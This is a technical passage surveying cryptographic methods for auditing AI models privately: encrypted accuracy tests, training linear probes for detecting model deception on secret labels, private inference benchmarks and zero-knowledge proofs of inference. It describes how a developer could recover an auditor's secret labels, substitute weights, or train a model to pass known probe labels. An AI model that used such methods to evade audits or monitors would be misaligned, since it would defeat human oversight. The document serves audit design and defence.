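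Noise is also a problem for the auditor, which can't tell whether the developer drew the number at random or chose a negative value to make the model look better.

### Accuracy and pass marks

Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of items they classify correctly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) proposes homomorphic encryption for accuracy tests by outside evaluators. Additively homomorphic encryption is not enough for this, because someone has to compare the model's score with a threshold to decide whether an item is classified correctly. The developer can only compute sums of the encrypted numbers with coefficients it knows, and no such sum is 0 for every score below a threshold and 1 for every score above it.

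The summary the auditor sends in the squared-error test does not even contain the accuracy. Take two tests with one feature, in which the true class of every item is 1 and the model predicts class 1 if the weighted input is positive and class −1 otherwise:

| Inputs | $G$ | $h$ | $Y^TY$ | Correct, for any positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 5 | 59 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| −3, −1, 7 | 59 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 |

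Every model has the same squared error on both tests, but a model with a positive weight has twice the accuracy on the first. To measure accuracy, the auditor has to send each item separately, and the parties have to run a secure comparison for each one, for example with Yao's encrypted circuits. They also have to hide the individual results and reveal only the total. Otherwise the auditor learns the predicted class of every item, which is enough for the slower attacks by Tramèr and colleagues.

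Checking the squared error against a pass mark is much easier, because it takes only one comparison however many items there are. The developer adds a random mask to its reply, so that the two parties hold additive shares of the error, and they run a small circuit that reveals only whether the error is below the agreed limit. This also slows down extraction of the weights, because an auditor who submits an invented summary gets a yes or a no instead of 90 weights, and would need about 31 tests to determine one weight with nine digits and a sign.

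### Training a probe on secret labels

Auditors of language models can also use linear models. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes these activations as its features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic version, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages the sums over the text, adds a constant, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. Google uses more elaborate probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) tested whether a linear probe can detect when the open model Llama-3.3-70B is being deceptive.

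For a model with secret weights, only the developer can compute the activations. The auditor may have labels that it wants to keep secret, such as which texts it counts as deceptive, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass on exactly those texts. So the developer holds the features $X$, with one row of averaged activations per text, and the auditor holds the labels $Y$, each 0 or 1. If the developer is to receive the probe, the two parties can use the three-message exchange that Hu and colleagues call standard:

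1. The auditor sends $E(Y)$, the labels encrypted under its own key.
2. The developer multiplies them by its activations, adds a random mask $R$, and returns $E(X^TY + R)$.
3. The auditor decrypts this and sends back $X^TY + R$ unencrypted.

The developer subtracts $R$. It knows $X^TX$ already, so it can solve for the least-squares probe by itself.

Most probes use logistic regression instead, and the same three messages work for it. The gradient is $X^Tp - X^TY$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities that the current probe assigns to the texts. The developer can compute $p$ from its own activations, so the gradient depends on the labels only through $X^TY$, which the developer needs just once. *PrivFL* has to replace the logistic function with a cubic polynomial and add a round trip, because the party with the data there doesn't know the weights.

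The first message grows with the number of texts, because the developer has to match each label to its activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, so a probe of one layer with that many transcripts would take about 1.3 billion multiplications under encryption. When a server multiplied encrypted labels by unencrypted features in Harvan and colleagues' experiments, each multiplication took about 40 microseconds. At that speed, one processor would need about 15 hours to do the multiplications, and the auditor would need about three minutes to encrypt the labels.

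### How the developer recovers the labels

Suppose three texts have one activation each, with values 1, 2 and 4, and their labels are 1, 0 and 1. The developer gets $X^TY$ = 1 + 4 = 5. If each label must be 0 or 1, no other choice of labels gives 5, so the developer can work out all three labels.

Hu and colleagues exploited this weakness in joint training. It takes its simplest form here because one party holds all the features and the other holds only the labels. With $n$ activations and $m$ texts, the developer can solve for every label if $m$ is no larger than $n$ and the texts' rows are linearly independent. With Llama-3.3-70B, this would expose the labels of any such set of up to 8,192 texts. *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019) acknowledges in its security analysis that its own protocol has the same weakness.

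Somewhat larger sets are not safe either, because the labels can only be 0 or 1. The developer can guess $m - n$ of them, solve for the rest, and check whether every answer is 0 or 1. With twenty more texts than activations, this takes at most about a million guesses. Guessing is infeasible with 163,016 transcripts, but the developer could use activations from more layers. Twenty layers of Llama-3.3-70B would supply 163,840 equations, if the auditor agreed to decrypt that many numbers.

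A better protocol would not solve this, since the finished probe contains the same information. The developer can multiply the least-squares weights by $X^TX$ to recover $X^TY$. When there are far too many texts for $X^TY$ to reveal the labels exactly, the developer can still run the probe on its own activations. If the probe is right on 99% of the texts, the developer recovers 99% of the labels.

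A malicious developer can learn all the labels much faster. In the second message, it can multiply the encrypted labels by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on instead of by its activations. The labels then appear as the binary digits of the sum, and a 3072-bit modulus can hold about 3,000 of them. Fewer than sixty decrypted numbers would reveal all 163,016 labels. The mask would hide this from the auditor, as in the packing attacks on training.

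The labels are safe from the developer if the auditor keeps the probe. One of Harvan and colleagues' methods fits this case. The party with the features, here the developer, computes $(X^TX)^{-1}X^T$ unencrypted, multiplies it by the encrypted labels and returns the encrypted probe. The auditor decrypts the probe and sends nothing back. But the auditor can use this method to learn the developer's activations. If it labels one text 1 and all the others 0, the "probe" it gets is a column of $(X^TX)^{-1}X^T$, and once it has all the columns it can compute every activation in the table. By spacing out its labels like the entries of $h$ above, it can read about 90 columns at a time if each entry takes up ten digits. The auditor also needs the developer to compute the activations for any new texts it wants to use the probe on.

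The developer has to run the model on the auditor's texts, so it sees them whichever party gets the probe, and it can try to label them itself. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained on labels from another language model acting as a judge, and a developer could label the auditor's texts the same way. Encrypting the labels is therefore only worthwhile if they depend on information that isn't in the texts. To hide the texts as well, the parties would have to run the language model on encrypted input, which is called private inference.

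## From linear models to language models

Private inference hides the auditor's texts from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor. A language model is far larger than a linear model, but most of its arithmetic is the same. Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by tables of weights. Additively homomorphic encryption is enough for these products because it only requires one factor to be known, and the developer knows the weights.

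### One linear layer

Neither party may see the numbers that pass between layers, so the two hold additive shares of them. Suppose a layer receives $x = (3, 5)$ and multiplies it by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which should give (11, 17). The auditor's share of $x$ is (10, −4) and the developer's is (−7, 9).

1. The auditor encrypts 10 and −4 under its own key and sends them to the developer.
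2. The developer adds its own share, which gives it encryptions of 3 and 5 that it can't read. It multiplies these by the weights to get encryptions of 11 and 17, subtracts two random masks, 40 and 20, and returns encryptions of −29 and −3.
3. The auditor decrypts −29 and −3, and the developer keeps 40 and 20.

The parties now hold additive shares of (11, 17). In the first layer, the auditor knows the whole input, so the developer's share is zero.

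Nassar's sub-protocol contains the same exchange, but his parties then need more messages to remove the masks. Here the masks can stay because the next layer takes shares as input.

The parties can even do all the encryption before the auditor has chosen its questions. Yang, Liu and Yao (2026), in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, have the auditor encrypt a random list $U$ in place of its data. The developer returns an encryption of $UW - R$, where $R$ is its list of masks. With $U = (6, 1)$ and the same masks as above, the auditor decrypts (−27, −22). When the test begins, the auditor subtracts $U$ from its share of $x$ and sends the difference, (4, −5), without encryption. The developer adds its own share, multiplies by the weights and adds $R$, which gives (38, 39). The two results add up correctly because

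$$(UW - R) + \big((x - U)W + R\big) = xW.$$

The test itself then needs only ordinary arithmetic and one short message per linear layer. But each $U$ can hide only one input, so the total amount of encryption does not fall. Yang and colleagues prove that the method is secure against semi-honest parties and count the operations it saves, but give no timings.

### Why packed ciphertexts replaced Paillier's

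With Paillier's scheme, the developer would need one exponentiation to multiply by each weight. Llama-3-8B uses nearly all of its eight billion weights for every token. At 40 microseconds per multiplication, the speed that Harvan and colleagues measured, one processor would need 3.7 days per token. Packing several numbers into each ciphertext would let the developer process twenty prompts at once, but it would not make a single prompt faster, because raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies all the numbers in it by the same number.

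Current systems use encryption based on lattice problems, such as CKKS, the scheme for approximate arithmetic that PP-LR uses for regression. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the secret key is a third polynomial, $s$. Computing $c_0 + c_1 s$ gives the message plus a small random error, which CKKS treats like a rounding error. With polynomials of degree 65,536, one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot. A single operation can multiply the number in each slot by a different known number. Another, called a rotation, shifts all the numbers by a fixed number of slots.

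To multiply a list by a table, the developer takes the table's diagonals. In the example, the main diagonal is (2, 4) and the other is (1, −1). It multiplies the encrypted list (3, 5) by the first, slot by slot, and the rotated list (5, 3) by the second:

$$(2\cdot 3,\; 4\cdot 5) + (1\cdot 5,\; -1\cdot 3) = (6, 20) + (5, -3) = (11, 17).$$

This takes two multiplications and one rotation instead of four multiplications. The saving is much larger when all the slots are in use. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.36 milliseconds for a multiplication by known numbers on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). That is about 11 nanoseconds per slot, about 3,600 times less than 40 microseconds, though part of the difference comes from the GPU.

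A rotation took 2.32 milliseconds, more than six times as long as a multiplication, so designers try to arrange the numbers to need few rotations. This is difficult when a model generates text, because it handles one token at a time and a token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of the slots. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the rest with interleaved copies of the same numbers, so that one multiplication covers several diagonals. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this cut rotations from 252 to 52 and the time on an ordinary processor from 26 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

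### Activations, softmax and normalisation

A model made only of linear layers would be no more powerful than a single linear layer, because multiplying by one table and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. Language models therefore put nonlinear functions between the linear layers. An activation function acts on each number separately. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and language models mostly use smoother versions called GELU and SiLU. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. Normalisation divides each number in a list by the list's standard deviation.

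The parties can't apply these functions to their shares separately. Suppose the hidden number is −2 and the shares are 5 and −7. ReLU should give 0, but applying it to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. Attention, the part of each layer that lets tokens draw on earlier tokens, is also a problem because it multiplies hidden numbers together, and neither party knows either factor.

Steps such as softmax take little time in an unencrypted model but a lot under encryption. In *SecDTD*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied BERT-base, a small language model with 12 layers, on inputs of 128 tokens. The last three matrix multiplications in each layer take 73% of the running time without encryption but only 34% with it, because earlier steps, including softmax, take a larger share.

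Four tools can handle these functions. One is the garbled circuit, the technical name for Yao's encrypted circuits. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and gives each wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's table so that a pair of input labels unlocks exactly one output label. The other party works through the circuit with one label per wire and never learns which bit a label stands for. The circuit can add the two shares, apply ReLU and subtract a new mask, so that the result is shared again. But the parties have to transfer an encrypted table for nearly every gate.

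In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets the one it chooses. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Suppose the auditor holds a secret bit $c$ and the developer a secret number $m$. The developer picks a random $r$ and offers $-r$ for $c = 0$ and $m - r$ for $c = 1$. The auditor receives $cm - r$ and the developer keeps $r$, so they hold additive shares of $cm$. The two parties can compare or multiply shared numbers by combining many such transfers.

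Function secret sharing needs much less communication. The parties first reveal the sum of the hidden number and a mask that neither of them knows. Suppose they want to know whether the hidden number is between 0 and 2, and the mask is 5. If the answer is yes, the masked number is between 5 and 7. Each party has a key for this interval, but neither key alone reveals the interval. Each party applies its key to the masked number and gets a bit that looks random, and the two bits differ only if the answer is yes. The parties need new keys for every value, and whoever makes the keys knows the masks.

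The fourth tool is fully homomorphic encryption, which can multiply two encrypted numbers, so the developer can evaluate a polynomial that closely approximates the function. Cachemir uses polynomials for SiLU and the exponential, and repeated multiplication for division and square roots. Yu and colleagues tested these approximations on Llama-3-8B without encryption. With them, the model predicted words in Wikipedia text as well as before, and its accuracy at recognising paraphrases was 71.6%, compared with 71.3% without them. They also found that the approximations of the exponential in some earlier systems fail on this model's wide range of values. As in PP-LR, the developer has to refresh the ciphertexts regularly. This operation, called bootstrapping, takes more than half of the total time in Cachemir.

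Some systems are faster because they change the model more. EncFormer replaces softmax, normalisation and GELU with simpler functions and retrains the model to work with them. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base scored 72.6% originally and 70.0% with the replacements under encryption. SecDTD drops the half of the tokens that look least important, repeatedly if necessary, and runs up to 4.5 times faster. A customer may accept such changes, but an auditor wants to know how the developer's own model behaves. A modified model with the same average accuracy could still differ from the original in the rare responses that a safety test looks for.

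### Hybrid systems, from GAZELLE to EncFormer

GAZELLE (2018) introduced the usual split for image-recognition networks, using packed homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the activations. Cheetah (2022) encoded the numbers as polynomial coefficients instead of in slots, which made rotations unnecessary, and replaced the garbled circuits with protocols based on oblivious transfer. Iron then applied the approach to BERT. BOLT, BumbleBee (2025) and BLB reduced the data that the parties must exchange.

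EncFormer continues this line. CKKS slots can hold complex numbers, and EncFormer uses the real and imaginary parts for two different values, which halves the data sent when the parties switch between encryption and shares. Zhu and colleagues compare it with three earlier systems on BERT-base with 128 tokens:

| System | Time at 1 Gbit/s with 0.3 ms delay | Time at 100 Mbit/s with 80 ms delay | Data exchanged |
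|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 minutes | 122.7 minutes | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.5 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | 2.1 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 2.2 GB |

The figures for the earlier systems come from their own papers, so part of the improvement may be due to hardware. The last column leaves out the data for switching between encryption and shares, which adds about 10% for EncFormer. EncFormer's times combine measured computation on an A100 with calculated network delays.

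Without encryption, the same GPU runs BERT-base in 4.5 milliseconds, about 30,000 times faster than EncFormer. For GPT-2, an early text generator of similar size, EncFormer takes 1.6 minutes for one pass over 64 tokens on the faster network and 6 minutes on the slower one.

Models that generate text need one pass for each new token. They normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each pass only has to process the newest token. *CryptoGen* (2026) adds an encrypted key-value cache to a hybrid system.

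### Encrypting the whole computation

With fully homomorphic encryption throughout, the auditor sends an encrypted prompt and the developer does all the computation. This suits an audit because the parties exchange little data and need no outside help, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes for encrypted inference, largely because each weight takes up far more space once it is encoded for multiplication with ciphertexts. *Cerium* uses a regularity in the encoding to compress it more than a hundredfold, and was the first to process a prompt with this model under full encryption, in 43 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to 21.6 seconds, for 128 private tokens on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs.

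Those times cover reading the prompt, which is enough to predict one token. Cachemir generates longer text with an encrypted key-value cache. On one A100, Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes per token when extending a 64-token prompt to 512 tokens in total. Yu and colleagues calculated this figure by timing the parts of a layer separately and adding the times.

To generate each token with Cachemir, the auditor has to decrypt the model's scores for all possible tokens, pick one, encrypt it and send it back. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, which picks the token under encryption so that the input's owner can go offline. With GPT-2 small on one H100 GPU, it takes 77 minutes to read a short prompt and then 544 seconds per token. When the two highest scores are nearly equal, it sometimes picks a different token from the unencrypted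 model. Kanpak and Unat argue that having to stay online defeats the purpose of handing the work to a server, but this matters less in an audit, because the auditor's computer can easily stay connected for days.

### Two servers and a dealer

The fastest published times for models of this size come from function secret sharing. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs one pass of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds on two GPUs. But its setting differs in that a client splits its input between two servers and trusts them not to pool their shares, and the weights are public unless stated otherwise. A dealer also prepares 160 gigabytes of keys in advance for this one pass, and the parties can use them only once.

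An audit has only two parties, and they have opposite interests. The developer and the auditor could take the places of the two servers, since each has a secret to protect from the other. They would also have to hide the weights, which requires extra work in the linear layers. The dealer is a bigger problem because it knows every mask and could pass them to the developer, who could then read the auditor's questions. The parties could create the keys together with another secure protocol, but the 6.6 seconds that Ma and colleagues report for making the keys does not include the time this would take.

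| System | Model and length | Hardware | Network | Parties | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncFormer, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | One A100 | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms delay | Two | 1.6 minutes per pass |
| Cachemir, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 64 to 512 tokens | One A100 | Not included | Two, one of them a server | 1.61 minutes per token |
| AR-HE, Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 33 tokens | One H100 | Not needed during the run | Two, one of them a server | 9.1 minutes per token |
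| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | Not included | Two, one of them a server | 21.6 seconds per prompt |
| FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 | Not included | Two non-colluding servers and a dealer | 10.6 seconds per pass |
| Linear layers only, Yang and colleagues | Any transformer | None | None | Two | No timings |

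### TRUCE, a platform for private benchmarks

Most work on private inference is meant for customers who want to keep their questions secret. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, applied it to benchmarks. They cite a survey which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to closed models simply by running tests on them. Their platform supports five arrangements, and the parties choose one according to whom they trust:

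| Who runs the model | Whom the parties must trust | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through an API | The developer, not to train on the questions | Weights and architecture |
| The auditor, with published weights | The auditor, to run the test correctly | Questions |
| A third party | The third party, with everything | Weights, architecture and questions |
| An enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read | The hardware | Weights, architecture and questions |
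| Both parties together, through the EzPC software | Both, to follow the protocol | Weights and questions |

EzPC does not hide the model's architecture, because both parties have to carry out the same sequence of operations. The other systems in this section share this limitation, which could be a serious drawback for developers who keep the design of their models secret.

For language models, EzPC relies on Sigma, the function-secret-sharing system that FuseFSS improves on. Rajore and colleagues compared it with an enclave and with a trusted third party, using cloud machines with one H100 each. The EzPC test used two machines with a 24 Gbit/s connection. They timed ten inputs for each model, with 100 tokens each for the language models:

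| Model and test | Items | Third party, per item | Enclave, per item | EzPC, per item | Data exchanged with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on film reviews | 1,821 | 1.4 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, a Hindi model, on sentence pairs | 5,010 | 8.3 ms | 8.5 ms | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama-2-7B on missing last words | 5,153 | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 s | 199 TB |
| VGG16, an image classifier, on photographs | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 3.2 TB |

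For Llama-2-7B, the enclave adds about 1% to the running time, while EzPC takes about 230 times as long. The whole test would take less than five minutes in the enclave and about 18 hours with EzPC. Rajore and colleagues call the EzPC times tractable, and they are for a test of this kind, but the two machines exchange 39 gigabytes for every item. Over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection, the EzPC test would take between 9 and 18 days, depending on how evenly the traffic divides between the two directions.

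Secret questions create another problem. If nobody outside can see the benchmark, a developer with a poor score can't check whether the questions were badly written or the answers wrong. Rajore and colleagues propose that an independent inspector check a random sample. The inspector names, say, 100 items at random, the auditor shows them, and the inspector judges each one. If fewer than 95% of the items in the benchmark are good, the chance that all 100 pass is at most

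$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

A dishonest auditor could wait to hear which items the inspector wants and then write good ones. To prevent this, the auditor first publishes a commitment to every item, which fixes the item without revealing it. The inspector then picks the sample, and the auditor opens only the commitments for the sampled items.

The check gives up some of the benchmark's secrecy, since the inspector sees 100 of every 1,000 prompts. The inspector also judges items one at a time, so it can find wrong answers but would probably not notice if the benchmark covered its subject poorly. For tests of the benchmark as a whole, Rajore and colleagues suggest running the quality check under encryption too, so that the inspector learns only whether the benchmark passed. An auditor could still show the inspector a good benchmark and use a different one on the model, unless the auditor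 proves that the two are the same.

### How long a benchmark would take

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts and wants a 500-token answer to each, or 500,000 tokens in total. PUMA, a system from 2023, needed about five minutes per token with Llama-7B. At that rate, generating them would take 4.8 years. PUMA also needs three parties who don't collude, so it would not fit an audit even if it were faster.

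Cachemir's 1.61 minutes per token is the best 2026 rate for a two-party system that can generate text with a model of this size. At that rate, the benchmark would take 559 days on one A100, or about 13,400 GPU-hours. The prompts are independent, so the developer could split them across a hundred GPUs and finish in less than six days, though each answer would still take about 13 hours. Without encryption, one H100 would need at most about seven hours for the whole benchmark, judging by the 53 milliseconds that Rajore and colleagues measured for a full pass of Llama-2-7B.

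The benchmark could run faster with a dealer both parties trust. If every token took one 64-token pass of FuseFSS, the benchmark would take about two months on one pair of GPUs. But most passes would be longer than 64 tokens, and the dealer would have to supply 80 petabytes of keys.

The running time depends mostly on the length of the answers. If each prompt has at most 128 tokens and a one-token answer, as in a multiple-choice test, the developer only has to process the prompts. At TurboFHE's speed, processing all 1,000 prompts takes six hours on eight GPUs. Private multiple-choice tests of small language models are therefore already practical between two parties, as long as both follow the protocol.

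The largest models have a trillion weights or more, at least 125 times as many as Llama-3-8B. If the running time grew in proportion, the 500,000 tokens would take about 190 years on one A100, and a single answer would take 70 days. It may grow more slowly. Kanpak and Unat calculate that Llama-3-70B needs only 3.7 times as many bootstrapping operations per token as Llama-3-8B, although it has nearly nine times as many weights. If the whole running time followed that trend up to a trillion weights, the benchmark would take about 28 years and a single answer ten days. A thousand GPUs could then finish the benchmark in ten days, if they had enough memory. The encoded weights would take about 140 terabytes even after compression, according to Jayashankar and colleagues' figures.

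Many very large models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. This saving is hard to keep under encryption because the choice of weights depends on the text, so a developer who saw the choice would learn something about the auditor's question. The simplest way to hide the choice is to use all the weights for every token.

Tests of agents are harder still. An agent may produce 100,000 tokens as it plans, calls tools and reads the results. Each token depends on the ones before, so the developer can't split that work between GPUs as it can split separate prompts. At Cachemir's rate per token, one such run would take 112 days with an 8-billion-weight model. The actual run would take longer, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones and the time per token therefore grows. The encrypted cache would also grow, from 17 gigabytes at 1,024 tokens to about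 1.7 terabytes at 100,000.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, avoid the growth in time per token by using Mamba, a different kind of model that summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size list. They processed a 2,048-token document with a 12-layer model in 77 minutes on one A100. But an auditor has to test the model the developer built, and can't swap it for one that is easier to encrypt.

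Tools add further delays. The auditor can decrypt each command, run the tool on its own machine, and encrypt the result for the model. This keeps the task secret, but a website or test server may time out during the hours the model needs to write its next command. The developer also sees how many tokens go in each direction, a leak that Jayashankar and colleagues, among others, exclude from their definitions of security. In an agent test, the lengths of the commands and results could distinguish a hacking exercise from a shopping task. To hide them, the auditor would have to pad every result to the same length, which would make the context longer and the test slower.

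## Binding both parties to the model and the test they agreed on

Most private inference systems assume that both parties follow the protocol, but in an audit either may have a reason not to. A developer gains from a good score, especially if a product launch depends on it. An auditor could sell the weights or favour one developer over another.

A score is trustworthy only if the parties computed it correctly, using the model and the test they agreed on. The model must also be the one that users get, and the test questions must measure what the auditor says they measure.

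Security against malicious parties guarantees only that the result is computed correctly from the inputs the parties enter. Even the trusted third party in its definition would accept any inputs. A party can therefore enter something other than what was agreed, which cryptographers call input substitution. In the earlier linear test, a model with weight 1.8 had a squared error of 0.2 on inputs 1 and 2 with correct values 2 and 4. If the developer enters 1.9 instead, the error is 0.05. That is the correct result for a model with weight 1.9, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change. The auditor can just as easily replace the agreed questions with harder ones.

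### Fixing the inputs in advance

Commitments are the usual remedy. A party combines its secret with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from the data, and it is infeasible to find other data with the same hash. The party can later open the commitment by revealing the secret and the random number.

Without the random number, a commitment to a short secret would hide nothing. If the auditor published a plain hash of each correct answer in a multiple-choice test, the developer could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

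For a long list of questions, the auditor can use a Merkle tree. The auditor hashes each question with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. With 1,024 questions, this takes ten rounds of pairing. The auditor can later open any one question by revealing it, its random number and ten other hashes, while the other questions stay secret.

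Both parties should commit to the model and the questions before the test starts. Otherwise the auditor could choose its questions after seeing where the model does badly, and a developer who saw the questions could train on them.

But a developer who has committed to the weight 1.8 can still enter 1.9 in the computation. Opening the commitment would expose the switch but also reveal the weights. The developer therefore has to prove, without opening the commitment, that the score comes from the committed weights.

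### Proving a score without showing the weights

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system for this. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and consists of a single message, so anyone can check it later without contacting the developer. For each test input $x$ with output $y$, the developer proves that it knows weights $W$ for which

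$$f(x, W) = y \quad\text{and}\quad H(W) = \text{the published hash},$$

where $f$ is the model and $H$ the hash function.

Their software, ezkl, translates the model into a long list of small equations. For a weighted sum, the developer supplies the running totals. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 5, the totals are 0, 6 and 1, and the equations are 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 − 1 × 5 = 1. For a function such as ReLU, the input and output must appear as a pair in a fixed table. The developer commits to all these numbers and proves that every equation holds.

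The test questions are public in this design, and the proof also reveals the general type of model. In the simplest version, the outputs are public too. Readers can use them to calculate other statistics, such as the accuracy for different groups of people, but a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. A further proof can combine the results and reveal only the overall accuracy. Such a proof is much harder for tests in which the model writes a program, because the developer would also have to prove what happened when the program ran.

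South and colleagues measured the time for one proof, which covers one output (for a language model, one token):

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
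| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The developer needs a file called the proving key to make the proofs, and the size of this file was the main limit on the size of the model. nanoGPT has fewer weights than the image generator but uses them more often, so it needs almost five times as many equations. Making the proofs for a test with 1,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT would take 32 days on one machine, though the developer could spread the work over many machines. Checking the proofs would take 45 minutes.

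The developer has to know the questions to make the proofs. South and colleagues also discuss private benchmarks, for which the parties would publish only a hash of the questions. This would hide the questions from the public but not from the party that runs the model. These proofs therefore suit cases where the weights must stay secret but the developer may see the test.

### Proofs for large language models

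Proving has become much faster since then. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT of the same size, compared with a published 237 seconds for ezkl. zkLLM was an early system for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference with Llama-2-7B under zkLLM, and *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for one pass of the 13-billion-weight version, after 986 seconds to commit to the model. Proving inference for small models no longer requires a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) proved 57 tokens per minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 270 million weights.

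In November 2026, two systems brought proofs to models of a more realistic size. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. Solberg compares the two:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
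|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Speed | 44 tokens per second | 111 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token of a reply | One token, unless the provider chooses a looser check of the whole reply |

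Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models. Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

These speeds are good enough for many audits. A multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take FlashProve about two and a half hours on one GPU. With Sable, the earlier benchmark of 1,000 prompts and 500-token answers would take about four hours. It would cost about ten dollars at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Under encryption, the same benchmark took 559 days with a model a quarter of the size. Proving that a model ran correctly is therefore thousands of times faster than hiding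 the questions from the developer.

Both systems prove computations by a slightly altered version of the original model. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests the computer handles at once. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 7% to 9% of positions. Average scores change less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Solberg found differences of at most 1.6 percentage points for two related models. But unless the developer also serves the whole-number version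 to users, the auditor has tested a slightly different model from the one they use.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider who serves the floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. Song proposes recording the real computation and checking a random sample of its steps, with an allowance for rounding, but this can only show that most of the computation was right. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes sampling further. The provider commits to every intermediate value, which takes about 6 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then opens the values along a path through the network. The client can check them in 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights on that path, and a single check may miss a deviation elsewhere. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers, in models up to Llama-2-70B.

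### Checking secret inputs against a commitment

When the questions have to stay secret too, the parties run the model on additive shares or ciphertexts. They then need to check that the hidden numbers in the computation are the ones they committed to.

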